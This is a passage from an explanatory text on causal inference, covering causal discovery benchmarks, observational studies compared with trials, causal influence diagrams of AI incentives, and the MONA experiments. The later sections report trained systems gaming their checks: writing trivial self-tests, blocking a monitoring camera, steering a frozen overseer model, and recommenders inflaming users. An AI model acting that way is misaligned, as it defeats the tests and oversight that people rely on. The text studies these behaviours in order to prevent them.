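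More observations help only up to a point. On systems of 30 variables, FoundCause scored 0.43 with 100 observations, 0.64 with 1,000 and 0.66 with 10,000, and two other pretrained networks got worse between 1,000 and 10,000. Most of the errors that remain with 10,000 observations must come from the methods themselves, or from graphs that the data cannot distinguish, rather than from chance variation in the sample.

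A method's accuracy also depends on whether its assumptions suit the system. LiNGAM, which relies on Shimizu's theorem, scores low on average but does relatively well on arrows that stand for simple linear effects.

Replacing 200 of the 1,000 observations with data from interventions brought modest gains. GIES improved from 0.47 to 0.52 on the scientific formulas but did not improve on the random systems. The score of IGSP, a method that compares the results of different experiments, fell from 0.40 to 0.13 when each intervention changed several variables at once.

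### Genes and wind tunnels

Biologists can now switch off one gene at a time in hundreds of thousands of cells, which lets researchers test an algorithm without a reference graph. If switching off gene A changes the activity of gene B, then A influences B, directly or through other genes, and a good algorithm should predict this. *CausalBench* (2022) tested algorithms this way on more than 400,000 measurements from cells with altered genes. Methods that used the interventions did no better than those that used only observations, and methods based on causal theory did no better than those without it.

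In the protein study, by contrast, interventions supplied nearly all the directions. The gene data are harder to analyse because they involve many more variables and because measurements of gene activity in single cells are noisy. The gene result therefore shows only that the available algorithms did not make good use of interventions on this problem, not that interventions are uninformative.

Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann (2024), in *The Causal Chambers*, built two devices whose causal relationships they understand. One is a wind tunnel in which fans push air past barometers, and the other is a tunnel with a light source, rotating polarising filters and light sensors. A computer sets some of the variables and measures the others, so researchers can quickly collect large amounts of real data, with or without interventions. The designers also checked their causal model of each device by experiment,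 so if an algorithm fails on the wind tunnel, an error in the reference graph is unlikely to be the reason. However, success there would be weaker evidence that the algorithm works on cells or economies, which were not designed to make their causes easy to measure and control.

### Job training

Researchers estimating a treatment's effect have an easier task than a discovery algorithm, because they usually know which variable might affect the other. They still have to find and measure the common causes. In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde tested this with data from the National Supported Work programme, which had given temporary jobs to a randomly chosen group of disadvantaged workers. The trial showed that the programme raised men's later annual earnings by nearly $900. LaLonde then replaced the trial's control group with men from national surveys and tried to recover this figure with the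 statistical methods economists used at the time.

Men in the surveys were mostly much better off than the participants. In one unadjusted comparison, the programme seemed to reduce earnings by more than $15,000. Adjustment removed much of this difference, but the estimates still depended heavily on the method and the comparison group. LaLonde concluded that economists could not rely on them.

In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba got within a few hundred dollars of the trial's result by matching participants with similar men from the surveys. They used only participants with two years of earlier earnings data. Jeffrey Smith and Petra Todd objected that their success depended on this choice. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) concludes from nearly four decades of such work that non-experimental methods can sometimes match an experiment, and that researchers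 now have better tools for judging when they do.

As with the kidney stones, these methods need the groups to overlap. If some participants have no counterparts outside the programme, the estimate depends on extrapolation. When Imbens and Xu restricted LaLonde's data to men with good overlap, different modern methods gave similar answers.

But the methods could agree and still be wrong, since they could all be missing the same common cause. A better check is to estimate the programme's "effect" on earnings *before* it began, which should be zero. On LaLonde's data, the methods fail this check. The participants had already been earning less than apparently similar men, for reasons the surveys did not record. The estimates that come close to the trial's result may therefore be partly due to luck, and a researcher without the trial would have had good reason to distrust them.

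### Drug trials

Medical researchers have made many more comparisons of this kind. The RCT-DUPLICATE project imitated 32 randomised drug trials using American insurance records. For each trial, the researchers looked for patients who would have qualified, compared those prescribed the different treatments, and adjusted for recorded differences between the groups. They chose trials that mattered to drug regulators and whose patients, treatments and main outcomes they could identify in the records.

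Shirley Wang and colleagues published the results in 2023. The correlation between the trials' estimates and those from the records was 0.82 across all 32 trials, 0.93 for the 16 that the researchers could imitate closely, and 0.53 for the other 16. The researchers divided the trials this way after seeing the results, so the contrast is only suggestive.

*Design Differences Explain Variation in Results* traces most of the disagreement to three features of the trials. Some started treatment in hospital, where insurance records don't show which drugs a patient receives. Others made patients stop a drug they were already taking, which doctors rarely do in ordinary practice. Still others tested drugs that take a long time to work, which patients in ordinary practice often stop taking early. In the last two cases, the trial and the records measure different effects, so their estimates can differ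 even if the adjustment is perfect.

Reviews of other studies find similarly mixed results. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* covers observational studies designed to imitate a trial. In 79% of comparisons, the difference between the observational and trial estimates was small enough to be due to chance, and 69% met a stricter standard of agreement between the estimates themselves. Even a perfect method would not score 100%, because an exact repeat of a trial, with the same number of patients, would give an estimate within the first trial's 95% confidence interval only about 83% of the time.

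Methods that are accurate on average can also make large errors in individual studies, and average accuracy is little help to a patient or doctor deciding about one drug. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* analysed 29 reviews of drug studies and found no significant average difference between observational studies and trials. Yet 43% of the comparisons showed what it classed as an extreme difference. In about 18%, the difference was statistically significant and the estimates pointed in opposite directions.

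Researchers who already know a trial's result may also, perhaps unintentionally, make choices that move their estimates closer to it. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* cites a study by Hemkens and colleagues that avoided this problem by using only observational studies published before the corresponding trials. In 16 comparisons, these studies overestimated the mortality benefits by a factor of about 1.3.

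### Advertising

Ad platforms have more data than insurance companies and can run very large experiments. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, used 663 Facebook experiments in which chance determined who could see an ad. They ignored the control groups and tried to calculate each ad's effect by comparing users who saw it with users who did not, adjusting for more than 5,000 recorded features.

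They did this in two ways. Matching compares users who had a similar predicted probability of seeing the ad. Double machine learning predicts who will see the ad and who will respond, then looks for a connection between the errors in the two predictions. The table shows the median "lift", the percentage by which the ad increased a response.

| Response | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
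|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a web page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Intermediate, such as adding a product to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late, such as buying the product | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Even the better method overestimated the typical effect on late responses almost fivefold. The samples were too large for chance to explain this. Facebook shows ads to the people it expects to respond, and heavy internet users both see more ads and buy more online. The thousands of recorded features evidently did not capture all of this selection. The number of features poorly predicts whether an adjustment will work, because leaving out even one strong common cause makes it fail.

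A typical ad also has a small effect, so even a modest bias is large by comparison. If people who see an ad would have bought 20% more anyway, a true lift of 5% looks like a lift of 26%. The same bias would matter much less for a treatment that tripled sales.

The drug studies had an advantage over the advertising studies because many of them compared patients taking different drugs for the same illness. These patients were already alike in having seen a doctor and received a prescription, so the adjustment had less to correct. People who see an ad may have little in common with people who don't.

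None of these comparisons measure how well adjustment works where no experiment is possible. There are no matching trials for questions about the lifelong effects of smoking or poverty, and these questions may involve common causes that are harder to measure than those in a drug study. Researchers studying them have to rely on checks like the one on earnings before the programme.

### Are graphs useful in practice?

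Most of this evidence concerns adjustment, which statisticians and economists can do without drawing a graph. Guido Imbens, who shared the 2021 Nobel prize in economics, argued in a 2020 essay that the literature on causal graphs offers few convincing applications to real problems in economics. He considers its common examples, such as smoking, tar and cancer, too artificial to show that methods like the front-door formula are useful. He also thinks potential outcomes, which describe what would happen to each person under each treatment, suit economists better. They can easily express an assumption such as "the offer of a drug never makes anyone less likely to take it", which arrows alone cannot show. In the 1990s, David Freedman and Paul Humphreys had similarly found the published successes of discovery algorithms unpersuasive.

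In his reply to Imbens, Pearl argued that economists cannot avoid the questions that graphs are used to answer. Anyone who adjusts for a set of variables assumes that, among people with the same values of those variables, the treatment is unrelated to the potential outcomes. Pearl considers this assumption almost impossible to judge directly. A graph breaks it down into claims about what causes what, which a subject expert can assess, and the back-door criterion then shows whether the assumption follows from those claims.

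Pearl is right that adjustment needs causal knowledge, as the reversal in the kidney stone data shows. But economists often get this knowledge by studying how people came to receive a treatment, for example through a lottery or an eligibility rule, and a graph may then add little. A graph is more useful when there are many variables and adjusting for some of them would make the bias worse. Imbens's complaint is strongest against the methods that depend most on graphs. The trials test ordinary adjustment, so their successes do not support the front-door formula or the longer derivations of the do-calculus.

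Researchers could test whether graphs improve ordinary adjustment by giving two groups the same observational data, asking only one group to draw a graph, and comparing both groups' estimates with a trial result that neither group had seen.

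## How does a causal graph show what an AI system has an incentive to do?

The earlier sections used causal graphs to predict the effects of a decision, such as giving a patient a drug. A graph can also help to predict the decision itself if we know what the decision-maker is trying to achieve. Developers train many AI systems to score as well as possible on some measure, such as the number of clicks on a web page. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) shows how to work out from a graph what such a system could benefit from knowing or influencing, even if nobody understands its internal workings.

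### Decisions without equations

Causal influence diagrams are based on influence diagrams, which decision analysts developed to help people make better decisions. Some variables in the graph are an agent's decisions, and others make up its score (its "utility" in the literature). An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the agent can observe that variable when it decides.

The version with equations is called a structural causal influence model. Each variable has an equation and a disturbance, except that a decision has no equation until the agent chooses a policy, the rule it uses to turn its observations into a decision. Adding the policy makes the model an ordinary structural causal model, so interventions and counterfactuals work as before. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected score. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), for example, uses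 these diagrams to formalise the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

One of the examples in *Agent Incentives* is a university that uses an AI system to predict applicants' grades. The university wants accurate predictions, but does not want the system to treat applicants differently because of their race or gender. The graph is

- Race → School → Education → Grade
- School → Prediction and Gender → Prediction
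- Prediction → Accuracy ← Grade

Prediction is the decision and Accuracy is the score. The system sees each applicant's school and gender but not their race. Race influences which school applicants attend, and the school affects their education, which affects their grades. Gender has no effect on grades.

To illustrate this with invented numbers, suppose there are two racial groups of equal size and two schools. School A takes 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, and school B takes the rest. At university, 70% of the students from school A and 40% of those from school B get high grades. The system predicts "high" or "low" for each applicant, and its score is the share of correct predictions.

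| What the system observes | Best policy | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| School | "High" for school A, "low" for school B | 65% |
| School and race | The same | 65% |
| Race only | "High" for the first group, "low" for the second | 59% |
| Neither | "High" for everyone | 55% |

### Value of information

The value of information of a variable is the amount by which observing it raises the best expected score. In the example, observing the school raises that score by 10 percentage points. Observing race adds nothing if the system also observes the school, but adds 4 points if it does not.

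We can often tell from the graph alone that a variable has no such value. To test X, we add an arrow from X to the decision if there isn't one already, then check whether the decision and the agent's other observations d-separate X from the score. If they do, X adds no information about the score once the others are known, so a policy that ignores X can do just as well. Gender has no value by this test. The path Gender → Prediction → Accuracy is blocked at Prediction, and the path from Gender through Prediction and School to Grade is blocked at School. School may have value because the path School → Education → Grade → Accuracy is open.

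When a variable passes, the graph "admits" value of information for it, meaning that the variable is valuable under at least one set of equations that fits the graph, though perhaps not under the actual ones. If 60% of the students from school B got high grades instead of 40%, the best policy would be to predict "high" for everyone. Knowing the school would then have no value, although grades would still depend on it.

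A dependence can be worthless in this way, so the test isn't necessarily complete just because d-separation is. Everitt and colleagues prove that it is complete by constructing, for each graph, a model in which observing X raises the score. In the simplest model, X is a coin flip and the agent scores 1 for naming the result, so observing X raises the expected score from 0.5 to 1. If the open path contains colliders, the construction resembles the example of two coins and a bell that rings when they match. An agent that hears the bell can work out how the second coin landed only if it also sees the first. The other three tests are complete in the same sense, so no test that uses only the graph could rule out more.

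### Response incentives

There is a response incentive on X if, under every optimal policy, a change in X would change the decision in some circumstances. To test for this, we delete the arrows into the decision that come from useless observations. The graph admits a response incentive on X if a directed path from X to the decision remains. The test works because there is always an optimal policy that uses only the useful observations, and a change in X can affect that policy's decision only by changing one of those observations.

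In the grade example, deleting the arrow from Gender leaves the path Race → School → Prediction. The system therefore has an incentive to respond to race, even though it never observes race and would learn nothing more from doing so. With the numbers above, at least 60% of applicants would have attended the other school and received the opposite prediction if their race had been different.

A decision about a person is counterfactually unfair if it would have been different had their race or gender been different. Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal policy is unfair in this sense exactly when there is a response incentive on that attribute. The grade predictor observes gender, so it could also be unfair with respect to gender, but this would not improve its performance.

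The proposed remedy is to stop showing the system the applicant's school. No directed path then leads from race to the prediction, so the incentive disappears. However, in the invented example, the redesigned system predicts "high" for everyone, and accuracy falls from 65% to 55%. It falls from 68% to 64% for the first group and from 62% to 46% for the second. The redesigned system is counterfactually fair, but someone who cares about equal accuracy would consider it worse. Knowing an applicant's race would also now raise the system's accuracy by 4 percentage points, so if the university later adds other information that reveals race, the system will have an incentive to use it.

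Some response incentives are desirable. A system with a shutdown button, for example, should respond when somebody presses it.

### Value of control and instrumental control incentives

A variable has value of control if the agent could get a higher expected score by choosing that variable's equation as well as its own policy. If the grade predictor could send everyone to school A, it could predict "high" every time and be right for 70% of applicants. The graph admits value of control for X if there is a directed path from X to the score after we delete the arrows from useless observations. This rules out gender, because its only path to the score runs through the prediction, and the predictor gains nothing by using gender. The path has to be directed because setting a variable affects only what is downstream of it, even though observing it can also give information about its causes.

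The grade predictor has no way to choose anyone's school. An instrumental control incentive exists only where an agent's decision can change its score by way of the variable in question. The second example in *Agent Incentives*, a system that recommends posts to a user and is rewarded for clicks, shows the difference:

- Original opinions → Model of the user → Posts
- Original opinions → Later opinions ← Posts
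- Posts → Clicks ← Later opinions

Posts is the decision and Clicks is the score. Every other variable has a directed path to the score, so they all admit value of control. But the posts cannot change the user's original opinions or the system's initial model of those opinions.

The graph admits an instrumental control incentive on X if a directed path from the decision to the score passes through X or ends at it. Only the later opinions and the clicks themselves meet this condition. The formal definition uses a nested counterfactual, which is the score that would result if X took the value it would have had under a different decision, while the actual decision kept all its other effects. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Everitt, Fox and colleagues suggest imagining two copies of the decision, one that acts only through X and one that acts in every other way. The incentive exists if the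 copy that acts through X can affect the score.

Suppose a user clicks on 30% of balanced posts, which leave the user's opinions unchanged. A calm user would click on only 20% of inflammatory posts, but these posts make users angry, and angry users click on 50% of them, so the optimal policy is to show inflammatory posts. If users saw these posts but kept the opinions that balanced posts would have left them with, the click rate would be 20% instead of 50%. The policy therefore succeeds by changing the user's opinions.

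### Redesigning the recommender

Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the system for predicted clicks instead of real ones. A separately trained model predicts the clicks from the posts and the user's original opinions. The graph then has no arrow from the user's later opinions to the score, so the system has no instrumental control incentive on those opinions. In the invented example, the predicted click rate is 20% for inflammatory posts and 30% for balanced ones, so the system shows balanced posts. The company's real click rate is then 30% instead of 50%.

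Whether the system avoids inflammatory posts depends on how the developers obtain the predictions. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) point out in *Discovering Agents* that developers usually train such a model on past clicks. If many of the clicks on inflammatory posts came from users whom such posts had already made angry, the model will predict a click rate near 50%, and the system will show inflammatory posts. *Agent Incentives* warns that the predictions must not include the effect of earlier posts, and suggests training the model on posts offered individually. But the causal influence diagram is the same whether or not the developers follow this advice.

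To show the difference, Kenton and colleagues add a "mechanism" variable for each ordinary variable, describing how that ordinary variable depends on its direct causes. When the developers train the model on past clicks, a change in how posts affect people's opinions changes how the model predicts clicks, which changes the recommender's policy. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the tests are reliable only if no mechanism other than a policy depends on another mechanism.

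Removing an incentive also does not remove side effects. In the redesigned graph, an arrow still runs from the posts to the user's later opinions. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) argue that the redesign is safe only if opinions are stable, meaning unlikely to change for the worse unless the system has an incentive to change them. If the posts that best suit a user's current views also happen to radicalise people, the system will radicalise users even without an incentive to do so.

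Farquhar and colleagues also generalise the remedy. They score the system only on the effects of its action that do not run through the protected variables. They calculate the score as if these variables had the values they would have had under some default action. Designers can, for example, use the user's original opinions as these values or simulate what a trusted policy would have led to. Beyond a single time step, experiments cannot identify the effects that the score counts, for much the same reason as with the speeding tickets, so designers have to use a simulator or rely on assumptions they cannot test.

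### Why the arrows must be causal

Value of information depends only on which variables carry information about which others, so we can work it out from any graph that implies the right independences. The other three concepts need the true causal graph. If we reverse the arrow between Race and School in the grade example, the graph still fits the same data under every policy. But it no longer has a directed path from race to the prediction, so race seems to have neither a response incentive nor value of control. Everitt and colleagues make this point with smaller graphs and give a similar example for instrumental control.

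Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, reach a related conclusion about the incentives that an automated decision creates for the people it judges. Suppose a software company's hiring system favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects, so applicants start contributing more. The system encourages improvement if contributing makes people better engineers, but if good engineers just tend to contribute more, it only encourages applicants to raise their scores without becoming better engineers.

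Miller and colleagues prove that anyone who can reliably design systems that encourage improvement can also find the directions of the arrows in a causal graph. Suppose we know that X and Y are directly linked but not which is the cause. We ask the designer for a system that encourages people to raise Y when X is the only thing they can change directly. Such a system exists if X causes Y. If Y causes X, changing X won't affect Y, so the designer has to report failure. Repeating this for every link gives the whole graph. The proof assumes that people can always raise an effect by changing one of its causes, which holds, for example, in faithful models with additive disturbances.

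A system can encourage people to improve a quality without using the causes of that quality as inputs. If it uses only a test score that reflects skill, people may still improve their skills, provided that a better score is easier to get with some studying than by cheating alone. So designers need to know how hard each change is for people to make, as well as what it causes.

Miller and colleagues' theorem shows that designing good incentives requires causal knowledge, which designers can get from assumptions or experiments. They stress that it does not show the task to be computationally hard. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) describes later work that obtains causal knowledge, for example by using published decision rules as instruments.

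Everitt, Fox and colleagues cite the theorem in arguing that one cannot infer most kinds of incentive without a causal model. Their claim goes further than the theorem, which is about people's incentives to improve. They list extending the theorem to other kinds of incentive as future work. The example of the reversed arrow is more direct evidence about the AI system's own incentives, because it shows two graphs that imply different incentives but that no one can tell apart from data of this kind.

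Somebody therefore has to supply the graph. This is easier for an AI system than for a disease, because the developers decide what the system observes and what it is rewarded for, but they still have to know how its environment works. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025), AI agents based on language models draw a causal influence diagram of their own task and refine it as they work. People can check the diagram, but any error they miss may mislead both them and the agent.

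### Yes-or-no answers and optimal policies

The tests show whether an incentive is possible, but not how strong it is. They give the same result for a recommender that could gain one click in a million by changing people's opinions and one that could double its clicks that way. We can calculate an incentive's strength if we know the equations as well as the graph, as in the invented examples, but developers rarely know the equations.

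The definitions also assume an optimal policy. A grade predictor trained on a few hundred students might use a chance correlation between gender and grades, although an optimal policy would not. Conversely, a poorly trained recommender might never learn that anger increases clicks. Knowing whether an incentive exists is therefore not enough to tell whether a system will behave well.

### More than one decision

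The four tests apply to a single decision, but many AI systems make long series of decisions. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe two ways to apply the tests to a series. One is to hold the policies for the other decisions fixed, but these policies would often change if the agent could observe or control something new. The other is to treat the agent's choice of its entire policy as one decision, though the tests then no longer show which individual decision an incentive belongs to.

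*A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) extends the test for value of information to problems with several decisions. The extended test requires that the agent still knows, at each decision, whatever matters from earlier ones. It deletes useless observations one at a time, because deleting one can make another useless. It does not cover the value of remembering the agent's own past decisions.

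Carey, Lee and Evans (2024), in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, consider agents that forget. Suppose an agent sees the result of a coin flip and presses one of two buttons. It then forgets the result and has to name it, knowing only which button it pressed. If it always presses the left button for heads and the right one for tails, it can score 1 every time. If it also forgot the button, it could expect only 0.5. Remembering the decision is valuable because the agent can use its choice of button to record the result, but none of the existing tests could settle whether the graph allowed this.

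Sanghack Lee and Elias Bareinboim published the most general of these tests in 2020. It has several conditions for declaring an observation useless, and Carey and colleagues prove that one of them is necessary. If that condition fails for every observation in a graph, and the graph passes the simpler checks from the single-decision case, each observation is valuable under some set of equations. They leave open whether the test as a whole is complete.

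*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) models decisions that repeat indefinitely by joining copies of a causal model end to end. In one of the simpler examples, a consumer decides how much to spend now, and the remaining savings link the first period to the next. Another variable, which can change over time, determines how much the agent values future rewards.

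The partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model of repeated decisions with incomplete information, assumes that agents form their beliefs rationally from what they have observed. Benthall and Lujan's processes do not require this assumption, and they let a modeller represent memory with ordinary variables, so an agent may forget things or have to choose what to remember. The framework is designed mainly for simulating economies and computer systems, and so far covers only a single agent.

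### More than one agent

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) introduced causal games, in which several agents each have their own decisions and scores. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) illustrates them with a job market. A worker, who is either hard-working or lazy, decides whether to go to university. A firm's automated hiring system can observe whether the worker went, but not whether they are hard-working. The worker gains 5 by getting a job and loses 1 by going to university if hard-working, or 2 if lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker.

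Agents in a game usually have no single best policy, because what is best for one depends on what the others do. Researchers look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent could do better by changing only its own. Suppose half the workers are hard-working. In one equilibrium, nobody goes to university and the system hires everyone. In another, everyone goes and the system hires only graduates. The graph and the equations are the same in both cases, but the hiring decision depends on education only in the second.

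The effect of an intervention also depends on who knows about it. Suppose the second equilibrium holds and a new law makes the firm hire every applicant. Workers who hear of the law in time will skip university, while the others will still go, even though it won't help them get hired. Earlier work on causal games assumed that either all agents know about an intervention before choosing their policies or none do. Mishra and colleagues allow each agent to know about some interventions and not others.

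In a game, information can even harm the agent that gains it, because an opponent who knows that the agent has learned more may act more cautiously. The single-agent tests can also miss an incentive that arises from two components working together. In a common design for AI systems that learn from rewards, an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" estimates how much reward each action will bring. The actor's score is the critic's estimate for the chosen action, and the critic's score depends on how accurate that estimate was. The action affects the state of the world, which determines the reward, but no path from the action to the actor's score runs through the state. The actor therefore has no instrumental control incentive on the state, even though the two components together steer it towards high rewards.

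Kenton and colleagues show that a less detailed graph, which combines the actor and critic into one agent, does reveal the incentive. This solves the problem for someone who already suspects that the two components act as one. A general test would need a definition of incentives for several agents at once, which Kenton and colleagues leave to future work.

### Finding the decisions by experiment

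The actor and critic example raises the question of which variables to treat as decisions. Kenton and colleagues propose answering it by experiment. They define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A firm would set a different price if its customers cared more about prices, whereas a rock that happens to block a pipe would not move if the pipe became wider.

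In the main example, a mouse on an icy floor can go left or right. It reaches its chosen side with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Going right therefore leads to the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. If the experimenters change the ice so that the mouse slips three times out of four, these probabilities swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change will go left. It will also go left if the ice stays the same but the cheese is usually on the left. These changes in behaviour show that the mouse's direction is a decision.

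To find out what the mouse is trying to achieve, the experimenters can make its chance of getting cheese independent of its position. The mouse then has no reason to adapt to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese. Nothing in the model depends on whether the mouse gets cheese, yet it adapts to changes in where the cheese is, so getting cheese must be its score.

The method provably recovers the correct diagram under demanding assumptions. The agents must respond optimally to every change, and always choose the same policy when several are equally good. Only decisions may adapt in this way. The experimenters must also be able to make any variable depend on its direct causes in any way they choose. This may be feasible in a computer simulation, but it is hardly feasible for a recommender with millions of users.

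The result also depends on where we draw the boundaries of the system. A thermostat would keep switching the heater on in a cold room even if somebody had rewired the heater to cool, so by itself it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, most AI systems trained on rewards have a fixed policy once training ends, so they are not agents by this definition, but the training process is. To apply the test to such a system, developers would have to retrain it for each change in its environment.

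*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the method's answer depends on how the problem is modelled. In an example with the same structure as the mouse, the method finds an agent if the model includes mechanism variables and no agent if it leaves them out, although the two models are essentially the same. The paper also objects to classifying every system as either an agent or not, and proposes a continuous measure of how goal-directed a system is, which does not need mechanism variables.

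## Do trained AI systems behave as the incentive graphs predict?

One way to test an incentive graph is to train the same system twice, once with a path to the score and once without it. If the graph is reliable, only the system trained with the path should learn to exploit it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tried this in *MONA* with reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward by doing something its designers did not want. They concentrated on hacks that take several steps, where no single action would earn the reward on its own.

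### Scoring one action at a time

In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions, and training makes the ones that lead to high rewards more likely. Let aₜ be the action at step t, sₜ the state of the world that results from it, and rₜ the reward for that step. Ordinary reinforcement learning scores aₜ by

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where γ, a number from 0 to 1, determines how much later rewards count. An action that earns nothing now can still get a high score by making later rewards possible.

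MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It scores the action by

rₜ + approvalₜ

where approvalₜ is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later on. The overseer might be a person or a model trained on people's judgements. The system can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that the overseer recognises as useful.

The graph has these arrows:

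- aₜ → sₜ → sₜ₊₁ → sₜ₊₂ → …
- from each state to the reward for the same step
- sₜ → approvalₜ (only in MONA)

An instrumental control incentive on a variable requires a directed path from the decision through that variable to the score. Under ordinary training, the score for aₜ includes every later reward. For any later step j there is a path aₜ → sₜ → … → sⱼ → rⱼ, so the graph admits an incentive to control every later state and reward. Under MONA, the score consists only of rₜ and approvalₜ. The arrows run forwards in time, so no path from aₜ to this score passes through a later state, and the incentive is absent whatever the structural equations are.

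The proof requires that the overseer's forecast does not depend on what happens later. The incentives on sₜ, rₜ and approvalₜ also remain, so a system could still gain by making a bad action look good to the overseer.

### A model that writes its own tests

In the main experiment, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) reads a programming problem, writes ten tests, each with an input and its expected output, and then writes a program. A fixed copy of Gemini rates the tests' validity and correctness, but not how well they cover the problem. The reward for the program is the share of the model's own tests that it passes, minus a small penalty for length. The test rating counts a tenth as much as passing the tests.

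Suppose, with invented numbers, that thorough and trivial tests both get full marks from the rater, and that the model's program passes 60% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. If we ignore the length penalty, ordinary training credits the test-writing step with 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 for thorough tests and 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 for trivial ones. MONA credits it with 0.1 in both cases.

Farquhar and colleagues trained models on 649 problems, running ordinary training and MONA ten times each with the same rewards, and kept another 500 problems for evaluation. After about 500 training steps, the models with ordinary training typically wrote one trivial test and repeated it ten times. When a problem asked for a program to sort a list, the test used the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and the program returned its input unchanged. Later in training, the programs returned a constant. The MONA models wrote programs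 that sorted the list. Ordinary training earned more of the measured reward, but MONA did better on high-quality tests that the models never saw.

The result agrees with the graph, although the graph does not explain all of it. MONA gave the models no incentive to write trivial tests, but it did not reward varied tests either, because the rater ignored coverage. The variety probably came from the models' existing behaviour, which MONA did not change. The starting point was also artificial, because Gemini was already good at such problems and the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

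### Blocking the camera

The second experiment uses a 4 × 4 grid with two boxes and a hole. An agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 points per step. A camera points at the hole, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. The designers want the agent to deliver one box, but it can earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then delivering both.

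Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculated how often trained neural networks did this, using data that the DeepMind researchers had released:

| Behaviour | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the camera and delivers both boxes | 91.5% | 0.0% |
| Delivers one box, as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% |
| Fails | 0.7% | 0.1% |

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether MONA worked only because its agents never discovered the trick of blocking the camera. They started MONA training from an agent that always blocked it. This agent unlearned the trick and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as one starting from scratch. This is good evidence that MONA worked because it changed the agents' incentives, at least in a world this simple.

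They also varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised, and found that it blocked the camera more often when it looked further ahead. When blocking the camera took two or three boxes instead of one, the agent began to do so only at longer horizons.

In these tests, the approval was calculated from how well an ideal agent would do from each position, a calculation that real overseers don't have. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, agents that looked only one step ahead solved the task less reliably. But even with large errors, agents performed well without cheating for some horizon a little longer than one step.

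Heath replaced the perfect approval with the predictions of simple trained classifiers. The best agent never blocked the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent this bad at pushing boxes into a hole has little opportunity to cheat, so the pilot does not show whether MONA remains safe with an imperfect overseer who is good enough to teach the task.

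### When approval depends on outcomes

In a third environment, a language model summarised loan applications and then decided on them. Ordinary training made its decisions depend on information it was supposed to ignore, but training with MONA did not.

The problem returned when Farquhar and colleagues changed how they calculated approval. A frozen model made the decision after each summary, and its reward became the approval. The model in training could no longer gain by cooperating with its future self, but it quickly learned to steer the frozen model instead. The new approval adds a path to the graph from the action through the summary and the frozen model's decision to the score, so the proof no longer applies.

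The safest overseer approves an action only if it would help them finish the task themselves. A less restrictive overseer predicts how useful the action will be to the agent, without seeing what the agent does next. At the other extreme, an overseer who waited for the final result and passed it back as approval would recreate ordinary reinforcement learning. Developers who want the benefits of MONA therefore can't use several popular methods of generating feedback automatically, because these judge each step by the outcome.

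### The cost in capability

MONA can only teach actions whose value the overseer recognises in advance. When the program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol, one of its moves looked like a blunder to top players, who later judged it brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have had great difficulty teaching such a move.

They also prove that MONA can do better than imitation. Suppose the approval for an action is the total future reward an expert would be expected to earn after it. MONA then picks the best next action, assuming the expert takes over afterwards. The expert's own action is one of the options, so the result is at least as good as the expert's play. If the expert's policy is optimal, MONA's is too. But it is optimal for the rewards as the designers wrote them, so if those rewards favour a hack, approval based on perfect forecasts of them would teach the hack.

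Farquhar and colleagues advised developers to monitor the AI systems of 2025 for reward hacking, and to consider MONA only once systems can find strategies that people cannot evaluate.

### Other ways to cut a path

MONA cuts every path through the future, whereas the path-specific objectives described earlier cut only the paths through variables that designers want to protect. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, who developed these objectives, an agent has to reach an ice cream. The long way earns 1 point, because the ice cream melts. The short way earns 10, but a person blocks it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary optimal agent pushes the person in and takes the short way.

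If the person's position is a protected variable, the score is calculated as if the person were still standing there, so the agent gains nothing by pushing them into the river and goes the long way. However, if the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way, and the method gives it no reason to rescue them.

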